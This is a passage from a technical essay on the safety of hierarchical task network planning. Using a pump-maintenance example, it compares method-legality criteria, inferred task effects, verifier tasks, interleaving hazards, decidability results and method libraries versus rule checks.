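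| isolate A, service A | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| isolate A, service A, restore A, isolate A | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| isolate A, service A, start A | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| isolate A, isolate B, service A, restore A | accept | accept | accept | accept |

All four criteria reject the method that omits the restore step, because no remaining step makes running(A) true. They give different results for the method that restores the pump and then isolates it again. One of its steps makes running(A) true, which satisfies downward compatibility and the criterion from Young's group, but the effect does not last.

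The method that ends with start A can never be completed, because start requires the pump to be off and no operator turns a pump off. Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion therefore rejects it. Yang's accepts it, because a step from another task might supply a missing condition partway through. That allowance is sensible in general but wrong for this site. The mistake is fairly harmless, since the planner would find no plan instead of a bad one. Bercher and colleagues call downward compatibility the weakest criterion but do not rank the others. A single ranking would be difficult because, as the table shows, Young's group and Yang each accept a method that the other rejects.

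The last method is the most worrying because it passes all four checks even though it isolates pump B for no reason and leaves it isolated. It passes because the checks test only what the task declares.

A fifth criterion, from Russell and Norvig's 1994 textbook chapter, would catch it. It requires every precondition of every step to be either supplied by another step or declared for the task, and here running(B) is neither. Bercher and colleagues exclude this criterion from their analysis because, when a task has several methods, declarations that combine their preconditions may not fit any one of them. For example, suppose the site adds a method for servicing a spare pump: start it, isolate it, service it and restore it. That method requires off(p), while the original requires running(p), so service-pump(p) would have to declare both, and no pump can satisfy both.

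All these checks depend on what people declare. If the site had listed serviced(p) as the only effect of service-pump(p), the method without restore would pass all four criteria. Bercher and colleagues prove a general version of this. They wrap each action in its own compound task and declare no preconditions or effects for any compound task. This turns any HTN problem into one that satisfies all four criteria and has the same solutions. The criteria therefore make planning no easier in general. Deciding whether a plan exists remains undecidable, and verification remains NP-complete. Bercher and colleagues also claimed that verification takes polynomial time when there are no compound tasks, but they withdrew this in an erratum because that case is NP-complete too.

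Declarations can also hide mistakes lower in the decomposition. Suppose service-pump(A) ends with a compound task, close-job(A), that declares no effects but has a method that isolates the pump again. Checking service-pump against the declarations of its subtasks does not reveal this mistake. Finding it requires following the decomposition down to the actions.

### Calculating what a task does

Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, take the reverse approach. They calculate a task's preconditions and effects from all its possible decompositions, so nobody has to declare them. Their definitions apply to totally ordered libraries and use two sets. E(c) contains every state from which at least one complete decomposition of task c is executable. R(s, c) contains every state in which c can end if execution starts in s. From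 these they define:

- **Mandatory preconditions**, the atoms true in every state from which the task is executable: prec(c) = ⋂ s, over all s in E(c).
- **Guaranteed postconditions**, the atoms true at the end in every case: post(c) = ⋂ s′, over all s in E(c) and all s′ in R(s, c).
- **Guaranteed effects**, the postconditions that were not already mandatory beforehand: eff(c) = post(c) − prec(c).
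- **Possible effects**, the atoms that at least one execution changes from false to true: poss(c) = ⋃ (s′ − s), over the same pairs of states.

Similar definitions cover atoms that become false. If no decomposition is executable from any state, the sets are undefined. For service-pump(A), again leaving out impossible states, the results are:

| Methods in the library | Mandatory preconditions | True afterwards in every case | Possible changes |
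|---|---|---|---|
| isolate A, service A, restore A | running(A) | running(A), serviced(A) | serviced(A) becomes true |
| isolate A, service A | running(A) | isolated(A), serviced(A) | serviced(A) and isolated(A) become true; running(A) becomes false |
| both of these methods | running(A) | serviced(A) | serviced(A) and isolated(A) become true; running(A) becomes false |
| isolate A, isolate B, service A, restore A | running(A), running(B) | running(A), serviced(A), isolated(B) | serviced(A) and isolated(B) become true; running(B) becomes false |

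The second row shows that the job ends with the pump isolated. When the library contains both a good and a bad method, a reviewer can spot the problem from the missing guarantee of running(A). The last row shows the damage to pump B that all four legality criteria missed. Someone still has to recognise these entries as mistakes, because the calculation shows what the library does but includes no information about what the site requires.

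Mandatory preconditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. With the extra method for spare pumps, service-pump(p) would have no mandatory preconditions, because one method needs a running pump and the other needs one that is off. The job still could not start on a pump that was already isolated. Two possible effects may belong to different decompositions and never occur together.

### The cost of exact answers

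Deciding whether a single atom belongs in one of these sets is as hard as planning. Olz and colleagues show that the problem is EXPTIME-complete in general for grounded, totally ordered libraries. It is PSPACE-complete if tasks cannot lead back to themselves, or can do so only through the last subtask of a method.

The proof turns each question into planning problems. To test whether running(A) is mandatory for service-pump(A), the procedure runs a planner from a state where every atom except running(A) is true. No plan exists, because isolate(A) is not executable in that state. If a plan exists once running(A) is also true, the atom is mandatory. One starting state is enough because the operators in this formalism never require an atom to be false, so extra true atoms can't prevent an action.

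To test whether running(A) is guaranteed afterwards, the procedure adds an atom that is true exactly when running(A) is false, then has a planner search for a plan that ends with this atom true. The guarantee holds only if no such plan exists. The planner may have to rule out every decomposition to show this.

Olz and colleagues also give a much faster approximation, which ignores whether the actions are executable. For each atom, it works as follows:

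1. Remove every action that neither adds nor deletes the atom.
2. Mark the compound tasks that can now decompose into nothing.
3. In each method, work backwards from the end to the first subtask that cannot disappear, and remove everything before it.
4. See which actions the task under review can still reach. If one of them adds the atom, it may become true; if one deletes it, it may become false. If all of them add it and the task cannot decompose into nothing, the atom is guaranteed to be true afterwards.

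To check running(A) for the original method, the procedure first removes service(A), then removes isolate(A) because restore(A) comes later. Only restore(A) is left, so the pump is guaranteed to be running at the end. For the method without restore, only isolate(A) is left, so the pump is guaranteed not to be running.

The approximation takes polynomial time. It can miss some guarantees, but those it reports hold as long as the task is executable. Its list of possible effects includes every change the task could make, and may include some that never happen. If isolated(B) is not on that list, a reviewer can trust that the job won't leave pump B isolated.

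Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, tested both versions on 26 totally ordered competition domains. Even allowing up to 15 days per problem, they could apply the exact version only to the first problem of each domain, with one exception, and some of those analyses did not finish. The approximation finished within 30 minutes on 887 of 953 problems.

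Where both versions produced results, the approximation found all the mandatory preconditions of compound tasks and all the effects guaranteed to make an atom false, but only 64 percent of the effects guaranteed to make an atom true. It also listed 2,784 atoms that might become true, of which 2,182 could, so about one in five was listed incorrectly. These figures cover only problems for which exact answers could be computed, and the approximation may do better or worse on larger ones. The algorithms can also check and correct handwritten preconditions and effects, which would let the pump site compare its declarations with what its methods actually do.

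There is modest evidence that people benefit from seeing the calculated preconditions and effects of compound tasks. Olz, Wierzba and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, showed 200 people with programming skills a small library for a robot arm that draws letters. Half of them also saw this extra information. All then had to work out which positions the arm would have visited. The median number of mistakes was 6 with the extra information and 8 without it. The difference was statistically significant overall (p = .03) but not for any single question. Some answers could be read directly from the extra information, and many participants struggled with HTN planning itself, so the study does not show how much the information would help an experienced reviewer.

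### Checking effects during planning

A verifier task moves the check from the library review to the planning itself. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, define it as a primitive task that has no effects and whose preconditions are the declared effects of a compound task. The planner places it directly after the subtasks of whichever method it has chosen. For the pumps, it would be this operator:

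| Operator | Must be true before | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify-service(p) | serviced(p), running(p) | nothing | nothing |

With the faulty method, the planner isolates and services pump A, then reaches verify-service(A). This step cannot be executed because running(A) is false, so the planner returns no plan unless another method works. The verifier would also detect the hidden fault in close-job(A), because it tests the state the actions produced, regardless of the subtasks' declarations.

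Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter introduced verifier tasks in 2008, in work on programs that learn methods from example plans. Methods learned from a single example always gave correct plans, but as the programs learned from more examples, the methods interacted in unexpected ways and some plans no longer achieved their tasks. The same problem occurred in ChatHTN, a planner that asks a language model for a decomposition when its own methods fail. Its hand-written methods produced correct plans on their own, but combining them with the model's decompositions made some plans incorrect. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues therefore add a verifier task after every decomposition, including those from hand-written methods.

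A verifier tests only the plan under construction, so a faulty method can go unnoticed in the library until a job requires it. The verifier also tests only the declared effects. The method that also isolates pump B would pass, because pump A ends up serviced and running.

Old results can satisfy it too. No operator at the site makes serviced(A) false, so the atom stays true after the first service. When the next service is due, the required state already holds, as with the round trip to New York. A method with no subtasks would therefore pass the verifier, and the pump would go without maintenance. The site could fix this by adding an operator that deletes serviced(p) when a service falls due.

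Problems that occur only during a job are harder to catch, because a verifier runs after the job and calculated effects reflect only the states before and after it. If pump A is the only pump running when its service begins, the original, correct method leaves the site with no running pump until restore(A). Pump A is running again by the time verify-service(A) runs, so the plan passes.

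## What approved methods allow in combination

A method can be correct and still contribute to a plan that nobody at the site would approve. The original method for service-pump is correct, but if a supervisor asks for service-pump(A) and service-pump(B) in no particular order, most of the resulting plans leave the site without a running pump.

Each job has three steps in a fixed order. Choosing which three of the six positions in the plan go to pump A therefore determines the whole plan, and the number of possible plans is

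6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

The approved methods allow all 20 orderings, and all 20 are executable because no step on one pump affects a condition that a step on the other needs. In two of them, the first pump is running again before the crew isolates the second. In the other 18, both pumps are isolated at the same time while pump C is off.

The number rises quickly with more jobs. Three such jobs can combine in 1,680 ways and four in 369,600, but a reviewer still sees one method with three steps. Trial runs may not expose the problem either, because SHOP2 returns the first plan it finds. If that plan finishes each job before starting the next, every trial gives a safe plan until something changes the order in which SHOP2 tries its tasks.

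Goldman (2009), in *A Semantics for HTN Methods*, warns that methods look like procedures but are not, because the planner selects and combines them before anything is executed, and may mix the steps of several. To make it easier to reason about what a method can lead to, Goldman translates SHOP2's methods into ConGolog, a language for concurrent programs. Two unordered jobs become two concurrent programs, either of which may take the next step at any point. A reviewer can then state an invariant, a property that every plan containing the method should have, and try to prove it. For the two pump jobs, a proof that some pump is always running would fail at the point where the second job may isolate its pump before the first has restored one.

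### Keeping two jobs apart

SHOP2's ":immediate" keyword can prevent such mixtures. When it is placed before a subtask, the planner must plan that subtask directly after the previous one, with nothing from other tasks in between. If the author puts it before both service(p) and restore(p), each job runs without interruption and only the two safe orders remain. If the author puts it only before service(p), six orders remain, and four of them have both pumps isolated at once.

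Leaving a gap between steps can also be useful. In the ZenoTravel library, Nau and colleagues use the keyword for most steps of a passenger's journey but not for the one right after boarding, so a second passenger can board the same plane before it leaves.

Another repair puts the site's rule into the operator itself:

| Operator | Must be true before | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
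| isolate(p) | running(p), and running(q) for some other pump q | running(p) | isolated(p) |

SHOP2 accepts this condition because its preconditions can contain "there is" and "for all". While C is off, isolating A leaves B as the only running pump, so isolate(B) has to wait for restore(A), and again two orders remain. Once C is running, the condition holds whatever happens to A and B, so all 20 orders are safe and the planner can use any of them.

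The truck example in Nau and colleagues' paper uses a third device, a flag. Dispatching a truck deletes the atom that marks it as available, and returning the truck adds the atom back. The pump site could likewise use an atom for a single isolation permit, which isolate deletes and restore adds back.

The table shows how many plans each safeguard allows in three situations. In the last column, the only task is to service pump A, which is the only pump running.

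| Safeguard | Service A and B, C off | Service A and B, C running | Service A, B and C off |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 plans, 18 break the rule | 20 plans, all safe | 1 plan, breaks the rule |
| ":immediate" before service and restore | 2 plans, both safe | 2 plans, both safe | 1 plan, breaks the rule |
| a single isolation permit | 2 plans, both safe | 2 plans, both safe | 1 plan, breaks the rule |
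| isolate requires another running pump | 2 plans, both safe | 20 plans, all safe | no plan |

The keyword and the permit both stop the jobs from overlapping. That has the same effect as the site's rule only when exactly two pumps are running. With three running, they forbid harmless plans, and with one running, they allow a plan that shuts the site down. Only the condition on isolate expresses the site's rule.

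A safeguard also applies more widely in an operator than in a method. In the truck example, the operator that moves a truck does not test the flag, so a new method that moved a truck without dispatching it first would ignore the reservation. By contrast, a condition on the isolate operator applies to every method that isolates a pump, including methods added later by people who don't know the rule. It also works the same under SHOP2's and HDDL's readings of method preconditions, because both test an action's own preconditions when the plan reaches that action.

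Even so, the condition on isolate covers only the moment of isolation. If the site added an operator stop(p) without a similar condition, a plan could isolate A while B was running and then stop B. A protection would prevent this by forbidding any action that makes a given statement false until another step lifts the protection. Goldman's example is a satellite that must keep its antenna pointed at a ground station while it sends data. At the pump site, isolate(A) could protect running(B) until restore(A). SHOP2 supports protections, but Nau and colleagues found flags and ":immediate" more convenient and did not use protections in the 2002 competition.

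### New methods change what old ones allow

Adding a method can make existing methods unsafe. Suppose staff sometimes inspect the spare pump, which the site describes with two new operators. The operator open(p) requires off(p) and makes opened(p) true, and close(p) requires opened(p) and makes it false. The method for inspect-spare(C) consists of open(C) followed by close(C). Its two steps can interleave with the three steps of service-pump(A) in ten ways, all harmless.

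Later, an engineer adds a second method for service-pump(A), which starts pump C, isolates A, services it and restores it. The original library excluded this cautious plan, and the method is an improvement by itself. Combined with the inspection, it gives five more executable orders. All five begin with open(C), because C must be off when the technician opens it. Four of them then start pump C while it is still open. The operator open is at fault, because it should have made off(C) false until the pump was closed again. No earlier method started a pump, so nobody had reason to notice the fault.

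Requiring another running pump before isolation would not prevent this accident, because at least two pumps run throughout. A reviewer who looked only at the new method would find nothing wrong with it.

Interactions between methods also caused the faulty plans that led to verifier tasks. *HTN-MAKER* (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008) presented a program that learns methods from example plans, and Hogg's dissertation on a later version suggests how such faults arise. The program works backwards from the effects a task should have. When it reaches a compound subtask, it considers the subtask's declared preconditions and effects but not its side effects. This does no harm in the example it is learning from, because the whole plan worked. But another example may provide a different method for the same subtask, and that method's side effects may undo something a later step needs.

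Hogg also describes a method for piling one block on another. Its last subtask is again to make the pile, so the method is correct if whichever method finishes the job is correct. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether it works without checking the library's other methods.

ChatHTN, a planner by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, used each of the language model's decompositions only in the plan it was building. The follow-up paper, *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), turns these decompositions into general methods that the planner can reuse. The library can therefore grow during use, and each new method adds combinations that were not possible when people reviewed the original library.

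### No program can check every library

For the two pump jobs, a program can find the dangerous combinations by listing all 20 plans. No program can do the equivalent for every library, because HTN planning is undecidable in general. This means no algorithm can determine, for every library, task list and initial state, whether a sanctioned plan exists. Erol and colleagues proved this in the 1990s, and Geier and Bercher give a short version of the proof in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*.

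Their proof relies on an older result that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they have a sentence in common. It turns any two such grammars into an HTN problem:

1. Each grammar rule becomes a method, with the replaceable symbols as compound tasks.
2. Each word w becomes two actions. The first grammar produces first(w), and the second produces second(w).
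3. The initial tasks are the start symbols of the two grammars, in no fixed order, followed by the action finish.

The operators below alternate between the two sentences, one word at a time. The initial state contains only turn-1. Here, finish makes the atom "forbidden" true to connect the proof to safety, whereas it has no effects in Geier and Bercher's version.

| Operator | Must be true before | Makes false | Makes true |
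|---|---|---|---|
| first(w) | turn-1 | turn-1 | turn-2, word(w) |
| second(w) | turn-2, word(w) | turn-2, word(w) | turn-1 |
| finish | turn-1 | nothing | forbidden |

Suppose both grammars can produce the sentence "pumps run". The plan is then first(pumps), second(pumps), first(run), second(run), finish. If the second grammar produced "pumps stop" instead, the plan could not continue after first(run), because second(stop) needs word(stop) and only word(run) is true. It also could not be completed if one sentence were longer than the other. A plan therefore exists exactly when the grammars share a sentence.

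Every plan for this problem ends in the forbidden state. To allow a harmless plan as well, one can put the initial tasks inside a single compound task and give that task a second method with no subtasks. The library then always allows the empty plan, and it allows a plan that reaches the forbidden state exactly when the two grammars share a sentence. A program that could check every library for forbidden states could therefore decide whether any two such grammars share a sentence, which no program can do.

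Nau and colleagues note that HTN planning can express undecidable problems even when tasks and atoms have no arguments. Variables and large numbers of objects are therefore not the cause of the undecidability. Classical planning without arguments is decidable, and so is checking a given plan against a grounded library.

A program that works through all derivations, shortest first, will eventually find a dangerous plan if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever. A site with a safe library may therefore never get the confirmation it wants from this search.

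### Restrictions that make the question decidable

The proof depends on two tasks whose steps can interleave and on methods that can lead back to their own task from any point in the method. Restricting either of these can make the problem decidable. *Tight Bounds for Hybrid Planning* (Bercher, Lin and Alford) reviews the restrictions known by 2022. *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks* (Zhang and Bercher) updates the list to 2025, including three restrictions that Dekker and Behnke studied in 2024. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a grounded model has a plan under each restriction. "Step" here means any subtask, primitive or compound.

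| Restriction | Complexity | Something an author could not write |
|---|---|---|
| Regular: at most one compound task in the task list and in each method, placed after everything else | PSPACE-complete | a maintenance round made up of service-pump(A) and service-pump(B) |
| Totally ordered: the task list and all methods fix the order of their tasks | EXPTIME-complete | two pump jobs that may go in either order |
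| Acyclic: no task can lead back to itself | NEXPTIME-complete | service one pump, then repeat for as many pumps as are due |
| Tail-recursive: a task can lead back to itself only through a method's last subtask | EXPSPACE-complete | open a casing, repeat the job on the casing inside it, then close the outer one |
| At most one compound task in the task list and in each method, in any position | Ackermann-complete | a maintenance round made up of service-pump(A) and service-pump(B) |
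| No step comes before a compound task | Ackermann-complete | isolate a pump before a compound repair task |
| No step comes after a compound task | Ackermann-complete | restore a pump after a compound repair task |

A NEXPTIME-complete problem can require an exponentially long proof, and an EXPSPACE-complete problem can require an exponential amount of memory. The Ackermann function grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. An Ackermann-complete problem is decidable, but a site could not rely on an algorithm with that worst case.

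Total order prevents interleaving. The supervisor would have to decide whether pump A or pump B comes first, and the 18 dangerous orders would disappear. An author could still write a single method that isolates A, isolates B and then services both, but a reviewer would see that sequence in the method. Total order makes more work for authors. SHOP required it, and according to Nau and colleagues, dropping this requirement can make libraries simpler and planning more efficient.

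The pump library is acyclic but can still interleave tasks, so it allows all 20 plans for the pumps. Without recursion, the number of decompositions is finite, and a program can in principle go through them all. The library's author has to limit every repetition, for example by writing separate tasks for rounds of one, two and three pumps, but this is a minor restriction at a site with a known number of pumps.

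Tail-recursive methods allow an open-ended round if the repetition comes last in the method. The planner could service one pump and then continue with the rest, but it could not start the rest of an open-ended round while the first pump was still isolated. Other compound subtasks are allowed if they can never lead back to the task being split. The nested casings break the ordering rule because closing the outer casing comes after the repetition. If the number of casings is known, the author can give each layer its own task.

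The first of the three restrictions from 2024 allows the nested casings, because it doesn't limit where the single compound task goes. The other two allow any number of compound tasks but rule out an ordinary maintenance procedure that isolates a pump, carries out a compound repair task and restores the pump.

Zhang and Bercher show that the problem can be Ackermann-complete even when the library has only one compound task and two methods. One method removes the task, and the other replaces it with a fixed batch of actions and another copy of the task. If the new copy may overlap with the batch in any way, the problem is Ackermann-complete. If the new copy must come after the batch, the problem is PSPACE-complete, whether or not the final state has to meet a goal. It drops to NP-complete only if there is no goal and the compound task comes last in the initial task list. For a maintenance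 round of this form, the library is therefore far easier to analyse if each batch must finish before the next one starts.

The version with a goal is the relevant one for safety, because the site can set the breach as the goal and check whether any plan reaches it. If the breach might be over by the end of the plan, the isolate action can record it by adding an atom that no action deletes. The library is then safe if no plan ends with that atom true.

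A library that is easier to analyse can still be permissive. Bercher and colleagues point out that every classical planning problem can be written as a regular HTN problem. At the pump site, the library could have a task called "work" with one method for each action and an empty method that ends the job. Each action's method would perform the action and then return to "work". This library meets the strictest restriction in the table but allows every executable sequence of actions. If isolate has its original preconditions, some of those sequences isolate every running pump.

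Undecidability also does not stop a site from proving that its own library is safe. The proof is short if isolate requires another pump to be running. At least one pump is running at the start, and only isolate, of the operators the site uses, stops a pump. At least one pump is therefore running after every action in every plan. If someone adds an operator that can stop a pump, the site has to check the proof again. The proof does not depend on the methods, so it holds for any library that uses these operators, however recursive, and for a classical planner with no library.

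## Whether the restriction assures more than checking arbitrary plans

The proof that at least one pump is always running depends only on the operators, so it covers any executable plan, whether it comes from SHOP2, a classical planner or an engineer. The site could therefore do without a method library, accept plans from any source and give each one a rule check, which tests an executable plan against its goal and a list of stated constraints. Whether the library gives stronger assurance depends on the assumptions behind each approach.

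The argument for the library is:

1. Competent people have reviewed and approved every method.
2. The planner adds steps to a plan only through those methods.
3. If every method is acceptable, every combination of methods is acceptable.
4. The operators and the initial state describe the site accurately.
5. Therefore, every plan the planner returns is acceptable.

The argument for the rule check is:

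1. The goal and the rules state everything that matters about a plan.
2. The checker correctly determines whether a plan is executable, reaches the goal and obeys the rules.
3. The operators and the initial state describe the site accurately.
4. Therefore, every plan that passes is acceptable, whatever its source.

Each argument's conclusion is true if its premises are. The argument for the rule check needs no premise about combinations, because the check tests the finished plan as a whole, but it does assume that the written rules cover everything that matters.

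### Generating plans and filtering them

SHOP2's algorithm uses only the methods, but a bug in the program could still put an action into a plan that the methods don't allow. An organisation can test the finished plan against the library instead of assuming that the planner followed it.

SHOP2 generates plans from the library. A filter takes an executable sequence from any source and accepts it only if the given tasks can be decomposed into it. The two approaches permit exactly the same sequences, those that are both derivable and executable, provided they interpret method preconditions in the same way. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) uses this overlap in its proofs. *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (Lauer, Zhang and colleagues) defines its version of an HTN problem as a classical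 planning problem and a hierarchy, and requires a solution to satisfy both.

Filtering plans by library is an old idea. In *Task-Decomposition via Plan Parsing*, Barrett and Weld (1994) had an action-based planner build plans and used a parser to recognise which unfinished plans matched the library. They turned the library into search-control rules that reject any plan extension the parser cannot match. They found that neither this approach nor ordinary decomposition was always more efficient.

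At the pump site, with the four original operators and the usual initial state, 44 sequences of three actions are executable, but only one is a sanctioned plan for service-pump(A). Of the 3,646 executable sequences of six actions, 20 are sanctioned for the jobs on pumps A and B. A filter that checks only finished plans might therefore have to reject thousands of sequences that SHOP2 would never build. Parsing unfinished plans avoids much of this work. Every sanctioned plan for service-pump(A) starts with isolate(A), so a parser can rule out 28 of the 44 sequences after one step. Generation can also waste work, since a decomposition may fail only at its last action.

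Some current planners combine the two approaches. According to Lauer and colleagues' work on verification, TOAD plans with a set that includes every sanctioned plan but may include others, then checks whether the plan it finds is sanctioned.

The choice also determines which program the site must trust. If the site only generates plans from the library, it has to trust the planner, including its search, its backtracking and, in SHOP2's case, its calls to outside code. If it filters plans instead, it has to trust only the verifier, even when nobody at the site understands the program that produced the plan. Verification is simple if the plan comes with a decomposition record, but can be NP-complete or harder without one. A site can also generate a plan from the library and then verify it with a separate program. Lauer and colleagues consider this extra check good practice for all developers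 of planning systems, and especially important in safety-critical applications.

A checker can therefore test whether an arbitrary plan could be built from the library's methods. Any advantage this test has over a rule check must come from what the methods contain.

### Allowing and forbidding

In 2002, SHOP2 competed against TLPlan and TALPlanner, two planners guided by hand-written rules instead of methods. Like SHOP2, both build plans forward from the initial state, but they may try any executable action. Their rules, written in temporal logic, identify bad states, and the planner backtracks when it reaches one. According to Nau and colleagues, the rules specify which parts of the search space to avoid, while methods specify which parts to explore.

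The competition did not show that either approach was better. SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems and TLPlan solved 894. TALPlanner solved 610, but it did not attempt the numeric domains. SHOP2 was usually the slowest of the three, and none of them consistently produced the best plans. These results concern search and plan quality, so they are not evidence about safety.

Restricting a planner to a method library is more cautious than checking arbitrary plans against rules when nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. The main difference for safety is the effect of an omission. If a site forgets to write a method, the planner cannot produce some good plan, and staff are likely to notice when they ask for it. A forgotten rule lets a bad plan pass the check, and staff may not notice until someone carries it out.

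This advantage applies only when a whole method is missing. A method that lacks a step or precondition lets bad plans through, just as a missing rule does. The advantage also disappears if the methods allow too much, as in the library whose single task, "work", could produce every executable sequence.

### What methods and rules can express

Temporal logic adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. □φ means that φ holds from now until the end of the plan, ◇φ that it holds now or at some later point, and ○φ that it holds in the next state. The site's rule about running pumps becomes:

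□(running(A) ∨ running(B) ∨ running(C))

Another rule could require the crew to put pump A back into operation whenever they isolate it:

□(isolated(A) → ◇running(A))

This would have caught the method that omitted restore. A rule can therefore constrain the whole course of a plan as well as its final state.

There are still patterns that such rules cannot express. Suppose the crew flushes a pump alternately with solvent and water and must always finish with water, but the planner has only one action, flush, for both. The number of flushes must then be even. A library can require this with two methods:

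flush-line(p) → nothing  
flush-line(p) → flush(p) flush(p) flush-line(p)

No formula in standard temporal logic can require it. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, explain that on finite sequences this logic can define only the "star-free" regular languages, which exclude patterns that depend on counting in twos or threes. The flush operator's effects can't record the count either, because, as Höller and colleagues prove, applying an ordinary classical action twice in a row leaves the same state as applying it once. An engineer could solve the problem by replacing flush with two operators, one for solvent and one for water.

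The table compares the sets of action sequences that each formalism can define.

| Formalism | Sets of plans it can define | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical operators and a goal | some regular languages | a pump is isolated before it is serviced |
| Temporal logic on finite sequences | exactly the star-free regular languages | exactly two flushes |
| Acyclic HTN library | exactly the finite languages | one of 20 listed plans |
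| Totally ordered HTN library | exactly the context-free languages | fit any number of identical locks, then remove the same number |
| Partially ordered HTN library | more than the context-free languages, but not all context-sensitive ones | two such lock procedures with their steps interleaved |

Methods are in principle more expressive than temporal-logic rules. For any such rule and any grounded planning problem, some totally ordered library allows exactly the executable plans that obey the rule. But no temporal-logic formula can define the lock procedure for an unlimited number of locks.

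Extensions of the logic reduce the gap. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer logic that covers all regular languages, including the even number of flushes, without raising the complexity class of the main reasoning problems. It still cannot express the lock procedure. Rules can also be hierarchical. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots*, arrange temporal-logic formulas in levels because single formulas for complex tasks become long and hard to interpret. They prove that the layered language is more expressive than the flat one.

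Expressive power matters little at the pump site. Its original library is acyclic and allows a finite number of plans for any task list, so a long enough formula could list them all. The rules there are inadequate only if nobody has written down what they should require.

### A requirement that nobody wrote down

Suppose the pumps carry a liquid that leaves a caustic residue, and experienced technicians always flush a pump before opening it. The engineer who wrote the method copied their procedure:

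service-pump(p) → isolate(p) flush(p) service(p) restore(p)

Nobody recorded the reason. The operator for flushing is in the model only because the procedure mentions it:

| Operator | Must be true before | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| flush(p) | isolated(p) | nothing | nothing |

Every plan the library allows for service-pump(A) includes the flush. The rule check tests plans against the site's goal that pump A be serviced and running, and its rule that some pump must always be running. The plan isolate(A), service(A), restore(A) passes this check even though it omits the flush, so the technician opens a pump that still contains residue.

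Both arguments assume that the operators describe the site accurately, but the rule check depends more heavily on that assumption. A method can keep a useful step even if the model omits the step's benefit. A classical planner that looks for short plans will always leave out the flush, because the flush does nothing in its model.

In *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains*, Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava (1998) regard methods as the domain author's prescriptions for good plans, so a plan must fit the methods as well as reach the goal. In their travel example, a person can reach the destination by getting on a bus and getting off again without buying a ticket. This plan is not a solution, because the method for going by bus includes buying a ticket.

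Defenders of the rule check can reply that the site should write the missing rule. It is short:

□(○service(A) → flush(A))

Here an action's name is true in the state immediately after that action, so the rule requires flush(A) to be the step just before service(A). But someone has to know that the rule is needed, and staff who have always flushed the pumps may not realize that flushing is a requirement until a plan leaves it out.

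The library's protection is also fragile, because it preserves an unwritten requirement only as long as every author copies the procedure that contains it. Suppose a new engineer adds a faster method for urgent jobs, with the steps isolate, service and restore. The library then allows plans without a flush. The checks on declared effects and the verifier tasks would accept the new method, because pump A ends up serviced and running. A written rule requiring a flush would still apply, whatever methods people add later.

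### Where a rule does better

Procedures that are approved separately can be unsafe when combined, as the 18 unsafe orders for the original two pump jobs show. Including the flush makes this worse. Each job then has four steps, so two unordered jobs can be interleaved in 70 ways. All 70 plans are sanctioned, but in 68 of them both pumps are isolated at the same time while pump C is off.

The one-pump rule rejects all 68 plans. One of them begins isolate(A), isolate(B). The checker calculates the state after each step and tests whether a pump is running. Pump B is running after the first step, but no pump is running after the second, so the checker rejects the plan. It doesn't need a record of which methods produced the plan.

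A condition on the isolate operator would have the same effect as the rule, as defenders of the library can point out. But that condition is itself a rule in another form, and it protects the site because somebody identified the requirement and applied it to every plan. Total order would also prevent the unsafe interleaving. However, if pump A is the only pump running, the library still allows it to be serviced, whereas the rule rejects the job at the first step.

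The table shows the results of the two checks on four plans for servicing pumps A and B, with C initially off. The last column gives the judgement of an engineer who knows about both the residue and the one-pump rule.

| Plan | Sanctioned? | Passes the rule check? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete the job on A, then the job on B, each with a flush | yes | yes | yes |
| isolate A and B, then flush, service and restore both | yes | no | no |
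| complete the job on A, then the job on B, without flushes | no | yes | no |
| start C, then complete both jobs in turn, each with a flush | no | yes | yes |

Each check accepts a harmful plan that the other rejects.

### Choices among sanctioned plans

A sanctioned plan can be harmful even if every method is sensible and no jobs overlap. Suppose the library has a task for servicing whichever pump the planner selects:

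```
method for   service-one-pump
when         running(p)
subtasks     1. service-pump(p)
```

When pumps A and B are both running, p can be either one. If pump B supplies the fire sprinklers and this fact is missing from the model, servicing B leaves the building without working sprinklers during the job. That plan is sanctioned, and it passes the rule check because pump A is still running.

SHOP2 makes such a choice whenever several methods, sets of objects or orders fit. The author can influence the choice of objects by ranking them. If the site ranks pumps by distance from the workshop and pump B is closer, SHOP2 will choose pump B whenever it can.

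Approving a method means approving a template, which may have far more filled-in versions than any reviewer will read. The method's text may not determine which versions are possible, because SHOP2's preconditions can call outside programs, as they did in the 2002 competition to compute shortest paths. If someone changes such a program, the library may allow different plans even though nobody has edited a method.

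The restriction does not control which sanctioned plan the planner returns, so a library is only as safe as the worst plan it allows. This is an objection to the idea that approving a library amounts to approving each plan. It applies at least as strongly to the rule check, which allows all the same plans and every other executable plan that reaches the goal, except those a rule forbids.

A site can reduce the risk by leaving fewer choices open. Here the method could require p to be a pump that no safety system depends on, or the supervisor could name the pump in the task. Both remedies work only if somebody recognises that the choice matters. A generator and a filter may also return different plans, even though they permit the same ones. SHOP2 tries options in an order that the method library's author can influence, while a filter accepts whichever sanctioned plan its source proposes. Replacing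 one with the other can therefore change how often the system returns a harmful plan.

### Using both checks

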